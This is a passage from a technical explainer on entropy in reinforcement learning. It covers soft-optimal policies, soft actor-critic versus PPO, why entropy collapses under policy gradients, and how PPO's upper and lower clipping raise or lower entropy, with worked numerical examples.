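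Another experiment in the 2017 paper gives a reason for caution about any gain. It tested two forms of Q-learning with entropy in the return, one with an entropy bonus and one with a penalty on the KL divergence from a uniform policy. The two differ only by a constant of τ log n per step, where n is the number of actions, which comes to 0.18 with six actions and τ = 0.1. The version with the bonus did slightly better than ordinary Q-learning, and the version with the penalty did worse. A positive constant at each step encourages longer episodes, so Schulman, Chen and Abbeel suspect that the benefit came from the constant.

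Yu and colleagues studied this effect in *soft actor-critic*, which is designed for the soft-optimal objective. It learns soft Q-values and fits the policy to their softmax. Their simplest example is a chain of five positions, where the agent loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the far end and the episode ends. At the start of training, its actions are spread uniformly over an interval of width 2, so their entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. With τ fixed at 0.2, each step adds about 0.14 from entropy, for a net gain of 0.09. Staying in the chain therefore gives more reward than finishing, and the agent rarely learned to reach the end.

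A simulated two-legged walker failed in a similar way. In one run, it did the splits and stayed on the ground, collecting entropy reward until the time limit. The algorithm was lowering τ automatically, but the walker was slow to recover even after the entropy reward had become very small.

Yu and colleagues then removed entropy from the Q-values and kept it only in the policy update. This turns soft actor-critic's objective into a one-step objective, whose fixed point is a softmax of ordinary Q-values. The modified algorithm did as well as the original or better across many continuous-control tasks, so leaving future entropy out of the return may be better if only reward matters.

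### Soft optimality is a different target

At any positive temperature, a soft-optimal policy generally earns less reward than the best possible policy (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) use a toy problem in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* to show that the shortfall in reward can be large even when the algorithm works perfectly.

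In the toy problem, an agent chooses a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and any other number leads to a bad state, and the agent then chooses again. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1 and any other number gives −20. In the bad state, every number gives −1. The temperature is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that maximizes reward should first choose a negative number and then a number close to zero.

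The soft-optimal policy maximizes reward plus entropy. For continuous actions, the entropy of a uniform choice is the logarithm of the interval's width, which is negative for widths below 1. In the good state, only an interval of width 0.2 is safe, so the entropy is log 0.2 = −1.61 and the soft value is 1 − 1.61 = −0.61. In the bad state, the agent can choose freely over an interval of width 2, so the entropy is log 2 = 0.69 and the soft value is −1 + 0.69 = −0.31. After discounting, the soft Q-values at the start are −0.603 for the good half and −0.304 for the bad half. The softmax of these values gives the bad half a probability of 57%.

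Zhang and colleagues trained both algorithms on this problem. Soft actor-critic settled in the middle of the bad half, and almost all its episodes ended with a reward of −1. PPO settled in the good half.

Soft actor-critic's result is more extreme than the exact 57%, partly because it used Gaussian policies. A Gaussian fits the narrow safe interval badly, which further lowers the good state's soft value. Using the learned Gaussians, Zhang and colleagues calculate soft Q-values of about −1.70 and −0.49, whose softmax would choose the bad half 77% of the time. A single Gaussian also can't divide its probability freely between the two halves, so it tends to concentrate on one side.

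PPO had no entropy bonus in this experiment. With a one-step bonus of the same weight, its resting point would still favour the good half. The policy would almost always pick a safe number in the good state, so the ordinary Q-values at the start would be about 0.99 and −0.99. With a difference of 1.98, the policy would choose the good half 88% of the time. It would earn an average reward of about 0.76, compared with about −0.15 for the soft-optimal policy.

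This conflict can occur beyond a single toy problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that we can add states to any problem with continuous actions so that the soft-optimal policy follows any distribution we want at a chosen state, while the policy that earns the most reward stays the same. The theorem concerns specially built problems, so we can't infer from it how often the conflict arises in practice.

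Their experiments suggest that it sometimes does. PPO did better than soft actor-critic at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, tasks in which a small error can be hard to undo. The two algorithms differ in many ways besides their objectives, but Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of soft actor-critic that switches to ordinary Q-values where the soft and ordinary values differ greatly. That version did better than standard soft actor-critic on both the vehicle and quadrotor tasks.

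Soft actor-critic did better than PPO on Hopper, on balancing a two-link arm and on getting around a wall. In the wall task, PPO moved towards the goal, collected the reward for getting closer and stayed in front of the wall. Its entropy coefficient was zero, so a bonus might have helped it find the way round. Entropy can increase reward by helping the agent escape a bad local optimum, but it reduces reward when the task requires precision. The soft-optimal policy is still the right target for someone who wants probabilities that encode soft values, even in the toy problem, where it earns negative reward.

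### Why ordinary PPO has no fixed temperature

Even with a single decision, an observer needs to know the temperature to turn log-odds into value differences. In PPO code that normalizes advantages, the temperature is c₂σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the batch's advantages. This temperature can change greatly during training.

Suppose c₂ is 0.01 throughout training. Early on, returns vary a lot and σ is 5, so the temperature is 0.05. Later, σ falls to 0.5 and the temperature to 0.005. If two actions always differ in value by 0.01, the policy would settle at a 55% probability of the better action at the first temperature and 88% at the second. Someone who assumed the temperature was 0.01 would infer a value difference of 0.002 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

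In a small problem, normalization can remove the information about value differences altogether. Say that the delivery robot has only doors A and B, which pay 1 and 0.9, and that it picks A with probability p. The standard deviation of its advantages is then 0.1 × √(p(1 − p)), and the condition for a resting point is

log(p/(1 − p)) = 0.1 / (c₂ × 0.1 × √(p(1 − p))) = 1 / (c₂ √(p(1 − p)))

The reward difference of 0.1 cancels out, so the condition would be the same if A's reward were 100 higher than B's. With c₂ = 0.01, the right-hand side is never less than 200, and it grows faster than the left-hand side as p approaches 1. The equation therefore has no solution, and the policy keeps moving closer to always choosing A. A resting point exists only if c₂ is at least about 1.5, which is far higher than the values people normally use.

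Random variation in the rewards restores a resting point. If each reward fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.5, σ can't fall much below 0.5 and the temperature stays near 0.005. The log-odds are about 20, but they depend on the fluctuations as well as on the 0.1 difference in average reward. In larger problems, advantages from other states in the batch also keep σ from shrinking toward zero. Two policies facing the same decision can therefore end up with different probabilities because one of them also faced riskier decisions elsewhere.

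GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group, so the temperature set by a separate entropy bonus varies from question to question. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard deviation is 0.5 when the model gets half its answers right and 0.22 when it gets 95% right.

Soft PPO avoids this problem because its entropy term is part of the reward. Normalization divides reward and entropy by the same σ, so the weight of entropy relative to reward stays at τ.

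The entropy coefficient is usually small, and sometimes it is zero or changes during training. Zhang and colleagues set it to zero in all their PPO experiments, while Wang and colleagues used values from 0.0005 to 0.01 when they tested the one-step version. *Proximal Policy Optimization with Adaptive Exploration* (2024) says that traditional implementations keep the coefficient fixed. It proposes multiplying the coefficient by the agent's recent return, scaled from 0 to 1, which gives the bonus more weight as the agent improves. *EPO* (2025), which trains language-model agents, tests PPO with a coefficient that decays during training.

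If the entropy coefficient is zero, no entropy term balances the rewards, so there is no temperature to recover. If the coefficient changes during training, the policy may still be adjusting to the latest coefficient when training stops. In that case, the final coefficient alone isn't enough to convert log-odds into values.

For robots, it is also a problem that the Gaussian policy uses the same standard deviation in every state, because a soft-optimal policy has a smaller one where errors do more harm. Near the best action a*, we can often approximate the soft Q-value by a parabola, Q(a*) − k(a − a*)²/2, where k measures how sharply the value falls as the action moves away from a*. The softmax of this parabola at temperature τ is a Gaussian with variance τ/k. At τ = 0.1, its standard deviation is 0.1 in a state with k = 10, and 1 in a state with k = 0.1.

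A policy with one standard deviation for all states can't match both. If the agent spends half its time in each kind of state, the variance that best balances reward against a one-step bonus is τ divided by the average k. The average is 5.05, so the standard deviation is 0.14 everywhere. An observer who assumed a soft-optimal policy would infer k = 5.05 in both states, which is about half the true penalty for errors in the delicate state and fifty times the true penalty in the tolerant one. The mean action still varies by state and shows which action the policy favours, but not how much worse the others are.

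Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the shared standard deviation makes the policy less interpretable, but they kept it because it worked better. When they let the standard deviation depend on the state, Soft PPO's average return fell from 3846 to 3055 on Ant, from 3105 to 1504 on Hopper and from 4994 to 2622 on HalfCheetah.

### Measuring closeness to the soft-optimal policy

The robot and Atari experiments compare returns, but a higher return doesn't mean a policy is closer to soft-optimal. In Zhang and colleagues' toy problem, a policy gets further from soft-optimal as it approaches the highest possible return.

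In *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*, Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) measure more directly how close a policy is to soft-optimal. They train policies to build objects such as DNA sequences or small molecules piece by piece, so that each finished object appears with probability proportional to a given score. The soft-optimal policy produces exactly these probabilities when the temperature is 1, there is no discounting and the final reward is the logarithm of the score. Additional rewards along the way correct for objects that the policy can build in several orders.

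Three problems had few enough possible objects, between about 65,000 and 161,000, to compute the exact *total variation distance* between the policy's distribution of finished objects and the target. This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no objects.

The Ent-PPO paper compared two versions of PPO that include entropy in the return. The first, "naive PPO", has the same form as Soft PPO: it computes advantages that include entropy, then reuses them for several passes over the batch. The second, Ent-PPO, also subtracts the KL divergence between the policy being updated and the policy that collected the data. With four passes over each batch, the two performed similarly, though naive PPO started slightly more slowly on one problem. With 16 or 32 passes, naive PPO levelled off further from the target.

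A choice between two equally good actions shows why Ent-PPO needs its KL term. The soft-optimal policy would choose each action half the time. Suppose the current probabilities are 45% and 55%. The less likely action gets a positive advantage because its −log π is larger. Naive PPO computes that advantage only once per batch, so it keeps raising the action's probability past 50%, and with ε = 0.2, clipping stops the increase only at 56%. On the next batch, the other action has the positive advantage, and the policy can overshoot in the opposite direction. Ent-PPO's KL term updates the entropy as the policy changes, so the gradient reaches zero at 50%. Without this term, the gradient is right at the start of each update, but the objective becomes less accurate the longer PPO reuses a batch.

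Zykova-Myzina and colleagues measure the distribution of finished objects, not the probabilities of individual actions. When the policy can build an object in several orders, different policies can produce the same distribution. In the DNA problem, the policy writes eight letters one after another, so each sequence has only one route, and matching the target distribution also means matching the soft-optimal probabilities for every letter. The study does not include PPO with ordinary advantages and a one-step bonus, so it shows how close a modified PPO can get to the target but not how far from it the usual version ends up.

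## Why does entropy fall during policy-gradient training?

Entropy falls when updates raise the probability of actions that are already likely. Policy gradients usually do this, because a partly trained policy tends to give good actions more probability than bad ones, and the gradient reinforces the good ones. Without an entropy bonus, nothing stops this until one action has nearly all the probability.

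### The covariance formula

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) express the change in entropy as a covariance. They assume a tabular softmax policy, whose stored numbers θ(a) are called *logits*. Suppose an update changes the logits in one state by small amounts Δθ(a).

1. An action's probability rises if its logit rises by more than the average. To first order, Δπ(a) = π(a) [Δθ(a) − m], where m = Σ π(b) Δθ(b) is the average change.
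2. The entropy −Σ π(a) log π(a) changes by −Σ (log π(a) + 1) Δπ(a). The changes in probability add up to zero, so the 1 drops out and leaves −Σ log π(a) Δπ(a).
3. Substituting the first line into the second gives

ΔH ≈ −Σ π(a) log π(a) [Δθ(a) − m] = −Cov(log π, Δθ)

The covariance weights each action by its probability. If the logits of likely actions rise most, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

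The next step is to find Δθ for a particular algorithm. The plain policy gradient changes each logit by η π(a) A(a), where η is the learning rate and A the advantage, so

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, πA)

The *natural gradient* measures the size of a step by how much the action probabilities change, rather than the logits. For a tabular softmax this removes the factor π(a), and

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, A)

PPO follows neither rule exactly. But Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) note in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that researchers often interpret it as an approximate natural gradient, and Cui and colleagues use the second formula for PPO-style algorithms.

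The second formula also shows what an entropy bonus has to overcome. A one-step bonus with weight τ acts like an extra advantage of −τ log π(a), plus a constant, so the natural gradient gives

ΔH ≈ −η [Cov(log π, A) − τ Var(log π)]

Entropy stops falling when the two terms are equal. They are equal at the resting point of the one-step bonus, because the advantages there equal τ log π(a) plus a constant.

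These formulas describe the entropy in a single state. They leave out that a policy's average entropy can also change because the policy starts visiting different states.

### One update that lowers entropy and one that raises it

At the delivery robot's original junction, doors A, B and C give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. The table shows one exact plain-gradient step with η = 1 from each of two starting policies.

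| | Door A | Door B | Door C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.898 |
| Change in logits | +0.078 | +0.009 | −0.087 | |
| After the update | 0.622 | 0.290 | 0.088 | 0.868 |
| Second policy | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.898 |
| Change in logits | +0.063 | +0.159 | −0.222 | |
| After the update | 0.113 | 0.375 | 0.512 | 0.958 |

The first policy already favours the best door. Its covariance is 0.030, and entropy falls by that amount. The second policy mostly goes to the empty yard, so learning makes it less certain. Its covariance is −0.075, so the formula predicts that entropy will rise by 0.075, but it rises by 0.060. The formula is less accurate here because it assumes small steps, and this step is larger.

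The rise in entropy is temporary. Once the robot has mostly stopped going to the yard, further learning concentrates probability on the better doors and entropy falls. Under the second policy, the probability of door B also increases more than that of door A, although A gives a higher reward, because the plain gradient multiplies each action's advantage by its current probability.

For the first policy, Cov(log π, A) is 0.150 and Var(log π) is 0.315, so under the natural gradient an entropy bonus would need a weight of about 0.47 to stop entropy from falling at that point. The usual PPO coefficients of 0.01 or less are far too small.

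### Likely and unlikely actions, good and bad outcomes

In practice, the algorithm updates on sampled actions and does not know the advantages of the others. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, work out the effect of a single sample. If the policy takes action k and the advantage estimate is Â, the update raises the logit of k by α(1 − π(k)) and lowers every other logit by απ(a), where α is the learning rate times Â. The entropy changes by

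ΔH ≈ −α [S(k) − Σ π(a) S(a)], where S(a) = π(a) (log π(a) + H)

The expression in square brackets is positive for likely actions and negative for unlikely ones. Its sign and the sign of the advantage give four cases:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likely action | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely action | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the two cases in the top row exploitation and error-correction, and the two in the bottom row exploration and suppression. Reinforcing a likely action makes the distribution more peaked, and punishing it spreads probability to the alternatives. Both effects reverse for an unlikely action.

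If an update changed only the logit of the action taken, the border between likely and unlikely would be a probability of e^(−H). Because the real update also changes the other logits, the border is higher, as Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, prove. At an entropy of 0.898, e^(−H) is 0.41, but the border for the robot's first policy is about 0.50. Door A is therefore the only likely action. The robot's average update then breaks down as follows, again with a learning rate of 1:

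| Door taken | Probability | Advantage | Entropy change if taken | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | +0.13 | −0.017 | −0.010 |
| B | 0.3 | +0.03 | +0.006 | +0.002 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.87 | −0.207 | −0.021 |

The last column sums to the 0.030 fall found above, apart from rounding. Most of that fall comes from punishing the unlikely bad door rather than reinforcing the likely good one.

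Wang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both prove that the expression in square brackets averages to exactly zero over the policy's own samples. Unlikely actions come up less often, but each has a larger effect on entropy. If every action had the same positive advantage, the average change in entropy would therefore be zero to first order. So the fact that the policy samples likely actions more often, and therefore reinforces them more often, is not enough to explain why entropy falls.

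Entropy therefore falls on average only if the advantages are related to the probabilities. Cui and colleagues attribute this relation to calibration, meaning that a model tends to be right when it is confident. In their experiments, the covariance was larger on easy questions than on hard ones, where high probability was a less reliable sign of a good answer.

### Why the policy does not settle at an intermediate probability

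With exact gradients and no entropy term, each action's logit moves in proportion to π(a) A(a). Softmax probabilities are never zero, so the logits stop moving only if every advantage is zero, which in a one-step problem requires all actions to have the same expected reward. If one action is best, its advantage is always positive, so its logit keeps rising and its probability approaches 1 without reaching it.

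The plain gradient gets slower along the way. If the robot has only doors A and B, which pay 1 and 0.9, each step changes their log-odds by 0.2ηp(1 − p), where p is the probability of A. With η = 1, that is 0.05 at 50/50 but only 0.002 at 99%. The natural gradient adds 0.1 at every step. Starting from 50/50, the approximate number of steps needed is:

| Probability of door A | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
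|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 66 | 540 | 5,060 |
| Natural gradient | 22 | 46 | 69 |

Each extra nine takes the plain gradient about ten times as long, which is the 1/t rate that Mei and colleagues proved in 2020.

The gradient is just as small when the better action is unlikely, so a bad policy can also be slow to change. One example in that 2020 paper has three actions with rewards of 5, 4 and 4. If the best action has a probability of 2%, the policy's expected reward is 0.98 below the maximum, but its gradient has a length of only about 0.024. At equal probabilities, the length would be 0.27, even though the expected reward would be closer to the maximum. A nearly deterministic policy has therefore not necessarily found the best action and may be stuck on a worse one.

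A small difference at the start can matter for the same reason. Mei and colleagues compare two starting policies for actions that pay 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Both give the worst action 94% probability. The first gives the best action 5% and the second-best 1%, and the second swaps these. Training converges quickly from the first policy. From the second, the logit of the second-best action initially rises more than four times as fast as that of the best.

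### Equally good actions

Suppose doors A and B both give a reward of 1, door C gives 0, and the robot initially chooses them with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. Any policy that never chooses C is optimal, so the rewards do not determine how often the robot should choose A rather than B.

With exact natural gradients, A and B have the same advantage, so their logits rise by the same amount and their odds stay at 2 to 1. The robot ends up choosing A with probability two thirds and B with probability one third. Li, Liu and Wei (2025) prove in *ϕ-Update* that, for a broader class of such updates, the policy converges even when several policies are optimal.

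The plain gradient multiplies each action's advantage by its probability, so A's logit rises faster than B's and the odds of A over B grow. In the limit of small steps, exp(−θ(A)) and exp(−θ(B)) decrease at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. A's logit can grow without limit, while B's levels off. A's probability therefore approaches 1, although the odds grow only with the square root of time. With η = 1, the odds reach 10 to 1 after about 190 steps and 100 to 1 after about 20,000.

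Sampling can push the robot toward one door even if it starts at exactly 50/50. Suppose only A and B remain, and each gives a reward of 2 or 0 with equal chance. The algorithm subtracts the exact average, 1, from each reward before updating, so the robot reinforces whichever door happened to give 2. Under the plain gradient, the log-odds follow a random walk with no tendency to return to zero. The steps are large near 50/50 and small near certainty, so over long training the robot spends most of its time nearly certain of one door, which is determined by chance.

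### Committing to one action

Noise can also make a policy settle on a worse action. How likely this is depends on the *baseline* b, which the algorithm subtracts from the return before updating. PPO uses its value prediction V(s) as the baseline. A baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average gradient unchanged, but it can change the direction of individual updates. If b is below every possible reward, each action the agent takes becomes more likely, even the worst one.

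Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call this *committal* behaviour in *Beyond variance reduction*. They study a sampled form of the natural gradient, which adds α(r − b)/π(a) to the logit of the action taken, where α is the step size here. Dividing by π(a) gives actions that the policy rarely takes a large update when they are sampled.

Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0, with baseline b = −1 and step size α = 0.1. Starting from 50/50, taking the better action raises its probability to 60%, and taking the worse one lowers it to 45%. The better action's probability rises on average, but each time the agent takes the worse action, the odds of the better one fall by at least 9.5%. If the agent keeps taking the worse action, its probability of taking the better one shrinks at least geometrically, so the sum of these probabilities over all future steps is finite. The agent therefore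 has a positive probability of never taking the better action again. Chung and colleagues ran this problem 100 times at each of three step sizes, for 200 steps per run. The share of runs that converged to the worse action was 5% at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

A baseline between 0 and 1 solves this problem because both possible updates then favour the better action. With more than two actions, the choice of baseline is less obvious. Chung and colleagues give an example with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, where the baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient can fall below 0.7. Taking the second action then reinforces it, and the policy may settle on it. They prove that with a larger baseline the policy converges to the best action with probability 1, even though the gradient is noisier. Low variance alone therefore does not prevent a policy from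 committing too early.

The 2021 paper by Mei and colleagues introduces the *committal rate* to measure how strongly an algorithm commits. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) defines it by assuming that the policy happens to sample the same action at every step. If the combined probability of all other actions then shrinks like t^(−κ), the committal rate is κ.

For the plain gradient with positive rewards and no baseline, the probability of trying another action shrinks like 1/t. The sum of 1/t is infinite, so the policy will eventually try one. Under the sampled natural gradient, the probability shrinks exponentially and its sum is finite, so the policy may never try another action. Mei and colleagues prove that the sampled natural gradient without a baseline has a positive probability of converging to any given action, while the sampled plain gradient converges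 to the best action in probability. Both results assume rewards without noise. They also prove that no algorithm of this kind can both converge faster than 1/t and be certain to reach the best action, unless it has outside information about which actions are best.

The natural gradient's failure depends on the baseline. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* shows that subtracting the true value function makes the natural gradient converge to the best policy, and suggests that this helps mainly by making updates less committal, rather than by reducing variance. PPO has to learn its value function, and when returns are improving quickly, the predictions can lag and be too low, which would make updates more committal. Subtracting the batch's average advantage corrects the overall level, but not errors in particular states.

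Similar effects may explain the results of an experiment by Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained a mathematics model with GRPO using only tokens with non-negative advantages, then did a separate run using only tokens with non-positive advantages. Final entropy was 0.015 in the first run and 0.88 in the second, so they conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of collapse.

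But for a single question with many sampled answers, the two average gradients point in the same direction, because making correct answers more likely is the same as making wrong answers less likely, so the difference in entropy must come from something else. It could come from sampling noise, since positive-only training reinforces whatever correct answer the model happened to find, much as a low baseline does. It could also come from the repeated updates on each batch, or from the different weights that the two versions give to easy and hard questions.

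### Token by token in language models

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, describe collapse as an imbalance between tokens whose updates lower entropy and tokens whose updates raise it. They trained the same mathematics model with eight updates per batch and, separately, with one. In both cases, entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly in the first 50 steps. Clipping never acts when there is only one update per batch, so collapse does not require it. Clipping does have its own effects on entropy, as *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves for random rewards.

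GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it reinforces the few unusual tokens in a correct answer as strongly as the many predictable ones. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) separates each token's effect on entropy into this shared advantage and a factor that depends only on the token and its context. The second factor can have opposite signs for two tokens in the same answer.

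Luo and colleagues use this to calculate how much reweighting would stop the fall. They multiply the advantages of unlikely tokens in good answers by a factor W and find the value at which the total entropy change is zero. Under their assumptions, this value exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to 1/T, where T is the length of the answer. The opposing effects nearly cancel, so a small reweighting is enough to make entropy rise instead. They argue that without reweighting the fall reinforces itself, because a lower-entropy policy samples fewer of the unlikely tokens that could raise entropy again.

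The largest effects come from very few tokens. In the first training step of a 7-billion-parameter model, Cui and colleagues found an average covariance of 0.003 over all tokens, but 5.65 over the top 0.02%.

### Where the tabular approximation fails

The general formula, ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δθ), holds for any softmax policy as long as Δθ is the actual change in the logits and is small. We use the tabular assumption to predict that change from the advantages. In a neural network, all contexts share the same weights, so an update to one token also changes token probabilities in other contexts. Optimizers such as Adam also rescale the gradient separately for each weight, so the logits no longer change in proportion to πA.

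Jin and colleagues observed this kind of spillover when they trained a model only on mathematics. Its entropy also fell on prompts from other domains, though by less. A tabular policy would not change in contexts that never appeared in training.

The predictions also do poorly in some direct tests. Hao and colleagues compared the covariance estimate of Cui and colleagues with measured entropy changes in three models and found correlations between about 0 and 0.05. Their own formula, which treats tokens separately and includes clipping, reached 0.39 to 0.42, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained. This formula assumes independent logits too, and it counts only the change in the sampled token's own logit, so it can predict the wrong direction of entropy change for tokens just above a probability of e^(−H).

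Other tests are more favourable. Cui and colleagues trained a model with GRPO without clipping and treated each whole answer as one action. The covariance and the rate at which entropy fell followed similar curves, and the covariance stayed positive throughout training. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) tested a covariance approximation on 44 pairs of successive checkpoints from 11 training runs. The approximation predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 pairs and explained 94% of the variation in the size of the change, with a median error of 13%. Errors at individual tokens may partly cancel in such totals, so these results are better evidence that the formula explains the overall fall in entropy than that it identifies which tokens cause it.

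## What does clipping do to entropy?

Entropy can collapse without clipping, but clipping changes how fast it falls and can make it rise. PPO's clipping works only by removing updates, so it lowers entropy when the removed updates would have raised it, and vice versa.

### When PPO removes a gradient

When the clipped term in PPO's objective is smaller than the unclipped term, the recorded action contributes nothing to the gradient, because the clipped term is constant. Otherwise the action contributes ρÂ ∇log π(a|s). The lower and upper clipping thresholds for ρ can be set separately, so we write them as 1 − ε_low and 1 + ε_high.

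Between the cut-offs, PPO always keeps the gradient. Outside them, there are four cases:

| | Ratio below 1 − ε_low | Ratio above 1 + ε_high |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Kept, and raises the probability back towards its old value | Removed by the upper clip |
| Negative advantage | Removed by the lower clip | Kept, and lowers the probability back towards its old value |

The upper clip therefore removes only pushes that reinforce an action, and the lower clip removes only pushes that punish one. Reinforcing an unlikely action raises entropy and reinforcing a likely one lowers it, while punishing has the opposite effects. This gives the effect of each clip, compared with the same update without clipping:

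| | Likely action | Unlikely action |
|---|---|---|
| Upper clip | Higher entropy | Lower entropy |
| Lower clip | Lower entropy | Higher entropy |

The upper clip can keep entropy lower or higher than it would otherwise be, depending on which action it limits. Suppose the delivery robot chooses doors A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.90. Good results at door C raise its probability, while A and B stay in the same ratio to each other. If the increase stops at the upper cut-off of 12%, the entropy is 0.93. It would have reached 1.01 if C had risen to 20%, so the clip keeps entropy lower. If door A gets the good results instead, and B and C stay in the same ratio, the entropy is 0.75 at the cut-off of 72%. It would have fallen to 0.61 if A had risen to 80%, so here the clip keeps entropy higher.

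### Unlikely actions reach the cut-offs first

In language models, the upper clip acts mostly on unlikely tokens. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with ε = 0.2. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the upper clip removes its gradient. The upper clip never stops a token with probability 0.9, because the token would have to reach 1.08. The same is true of any token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. In the paper's training runs, the tokens that the upper clip stopped had an average probability below 0.2.

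The lower clip also reaches unlikely tokens first, although it can act on likely ones too. The table shows how far the log-odds of an action against all the others must move before each clip acts:

| Starting probability | Rise needed for the upper clip | Fall needed for the lower clip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | Never reached | 1.25 |

The remedy in *DAPO* is *clip-higher*, which raises ε_high to 0.28 and leaves ε_low at 0.2. A token with probability 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012. The difference compounds over batches. If every batch pushed the token to the cut-off, it would take 22 batches to reach a probability of one half with ε_high = 0.2, and 16 with 0.28. Yu, Zhang and colleagues kept ε_low at 0.2 because they expected a larger value to push unlikely tokens towards zero and shrink the range of answers the model samples.

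*DAPO: An Open-Source LLM Reinforcement Learning System at Scale* tested clip-higher on a 32-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics. With the standard clipping limits, entropy fell quickly and some groups of sampled answers became nearly identical. Clip-higher kept entropy higher and the answers more varied. Adding it raised the score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 36% to 38%, a small part of the rise from 30% to 50% that the full set of changes produced. The largest single gain came from discarding questions that the model always or never answered correctly. The changes were added one after another, so clip-higher's gain might have been larger or smaller in a different order.

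### Why the two clips have opposite effects

Park, Kim and colleagues, in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this intuition into a theorem. To isolate clipping, they consider random rewards, which make the advantage independent of the action and equally likely to be positive or negative. The rewards then have no average effect on entropy to first order. For a tabular softmax policy and a plain gradient step, what remains is

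ΔH ≈ c [ p (S̄ − S̄_low) − q (S̄ − S̄_up) ]

Here S(a) = π(a)(log π(a) + H), which determines how a single sample affects entropy. S̄ is its average over actions drawn from the current policy. S̄_low and S̄_up are its averages over the actions whose ratios lie below the lower cut-off and above the upper cut-off, and p and q are the respective probabilities of drawing such actions. The positive constant c contains the learning rate, the frequency of the state and the typical size of an advantage.

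Two facts determine the signs.

1. S̄ is never negative. It equals the covariance between π(a) and log π(a), which always rise and fall together.
2. S(a) is zero or negative for any action with a probability of at most e^(−H).

If every action beyond a cut-off is that unlikely, both differences in parentheses are positive or zero, so the lower clip raises entropy and the upper clip lowers it. With real rewards, the formula has a third term for the effect of the rewards, which is the covariance from the account of entropy collapse. Each clipped action also counts in proportion to its advantage, but the signs stay the same.

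The theorem guarantees these signs when one action holds nearly all the probability, which Park and colleagues call the *heavy-head* assumption. For about 150,000 tokens and small steps, the top token must have a probability of roughly 98.7% or more. A probability of 98.7% can grow by a factor of at most 1.013, so the top token can hardly reach the upper cut-off. Every other token's probability must also stay below e^(−H), which is harder to guarantee with a large vocabulary because many tiny probabilities can add up to a lot of entropy.

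The proof covers only one update on one sampled token, which must be the dominant one. With the plain gradient, such an update rarely causes any clipping. For a vocabulary of this size and cut-offs of 0.2, the learning rate times the advantage would have to be at least about 8 to move any token past a cut-off. If no token gets that far, the inequalities hold only because both sides are zero. Park and colleagues prove a matching result for the natural gradient, where a product of about 0.2 is enough. Real training makes many updates on each batch with a different optimizer, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem of what happens in practice.

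How often does one token dominate? Park and colleagues counted the positions where it did while training a model from the Qwen family, with 3 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Training step | Top token at least 70% | At least 90% | At least 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 78% | 63% |
| 120 | 95% | 89% | 80% |
| 240 | 96% | 91% | 84% |
| 360 | 97% | 92% | 86% |

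The last column is the closest to the theorem's condition. Before reinforcement learning, the equivalent figure was 76% to 86% for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 50% to 70% for a Llama model with 70 billion, depending on the problems. So the condition holds at most positions, and at more of them as training proceeds. But a position where one token has 99% of the probability contributes very little entropy. Most of a model's entropy probably comes from the other positions, where the theorem doesn't apply. The signs can still be correct at those positions, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

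For contrast, Park and colleagues trained a model with random initial weights, whose token probabilities are nearly equal. They gave it random rewards and tightened the cut-offs to 0.02, since clipping almost never occurred at 0.2. Over 30 passes through the data, the model's entropy varied by less than 0.0001. This result agrees with the formula, because S(a) is zero for every action when all probabilities are equal. The experiment doesn't test the case where clipping acts on likely actions and the formula predicts the opposite signs.

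### Training on random rewards

Park and colleagues tested the effect of clipping directly by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and rewarding each answer by coin toss, so that the model had nothing to learn. They used no entropy bonus and no penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Entropy fell when both clips were set to 0.2, and rose when the lower clip stayed at 0.2 and the upper clip was removed. Tightening the lower clip raised entropy, and tightening the upper clip lowered it.

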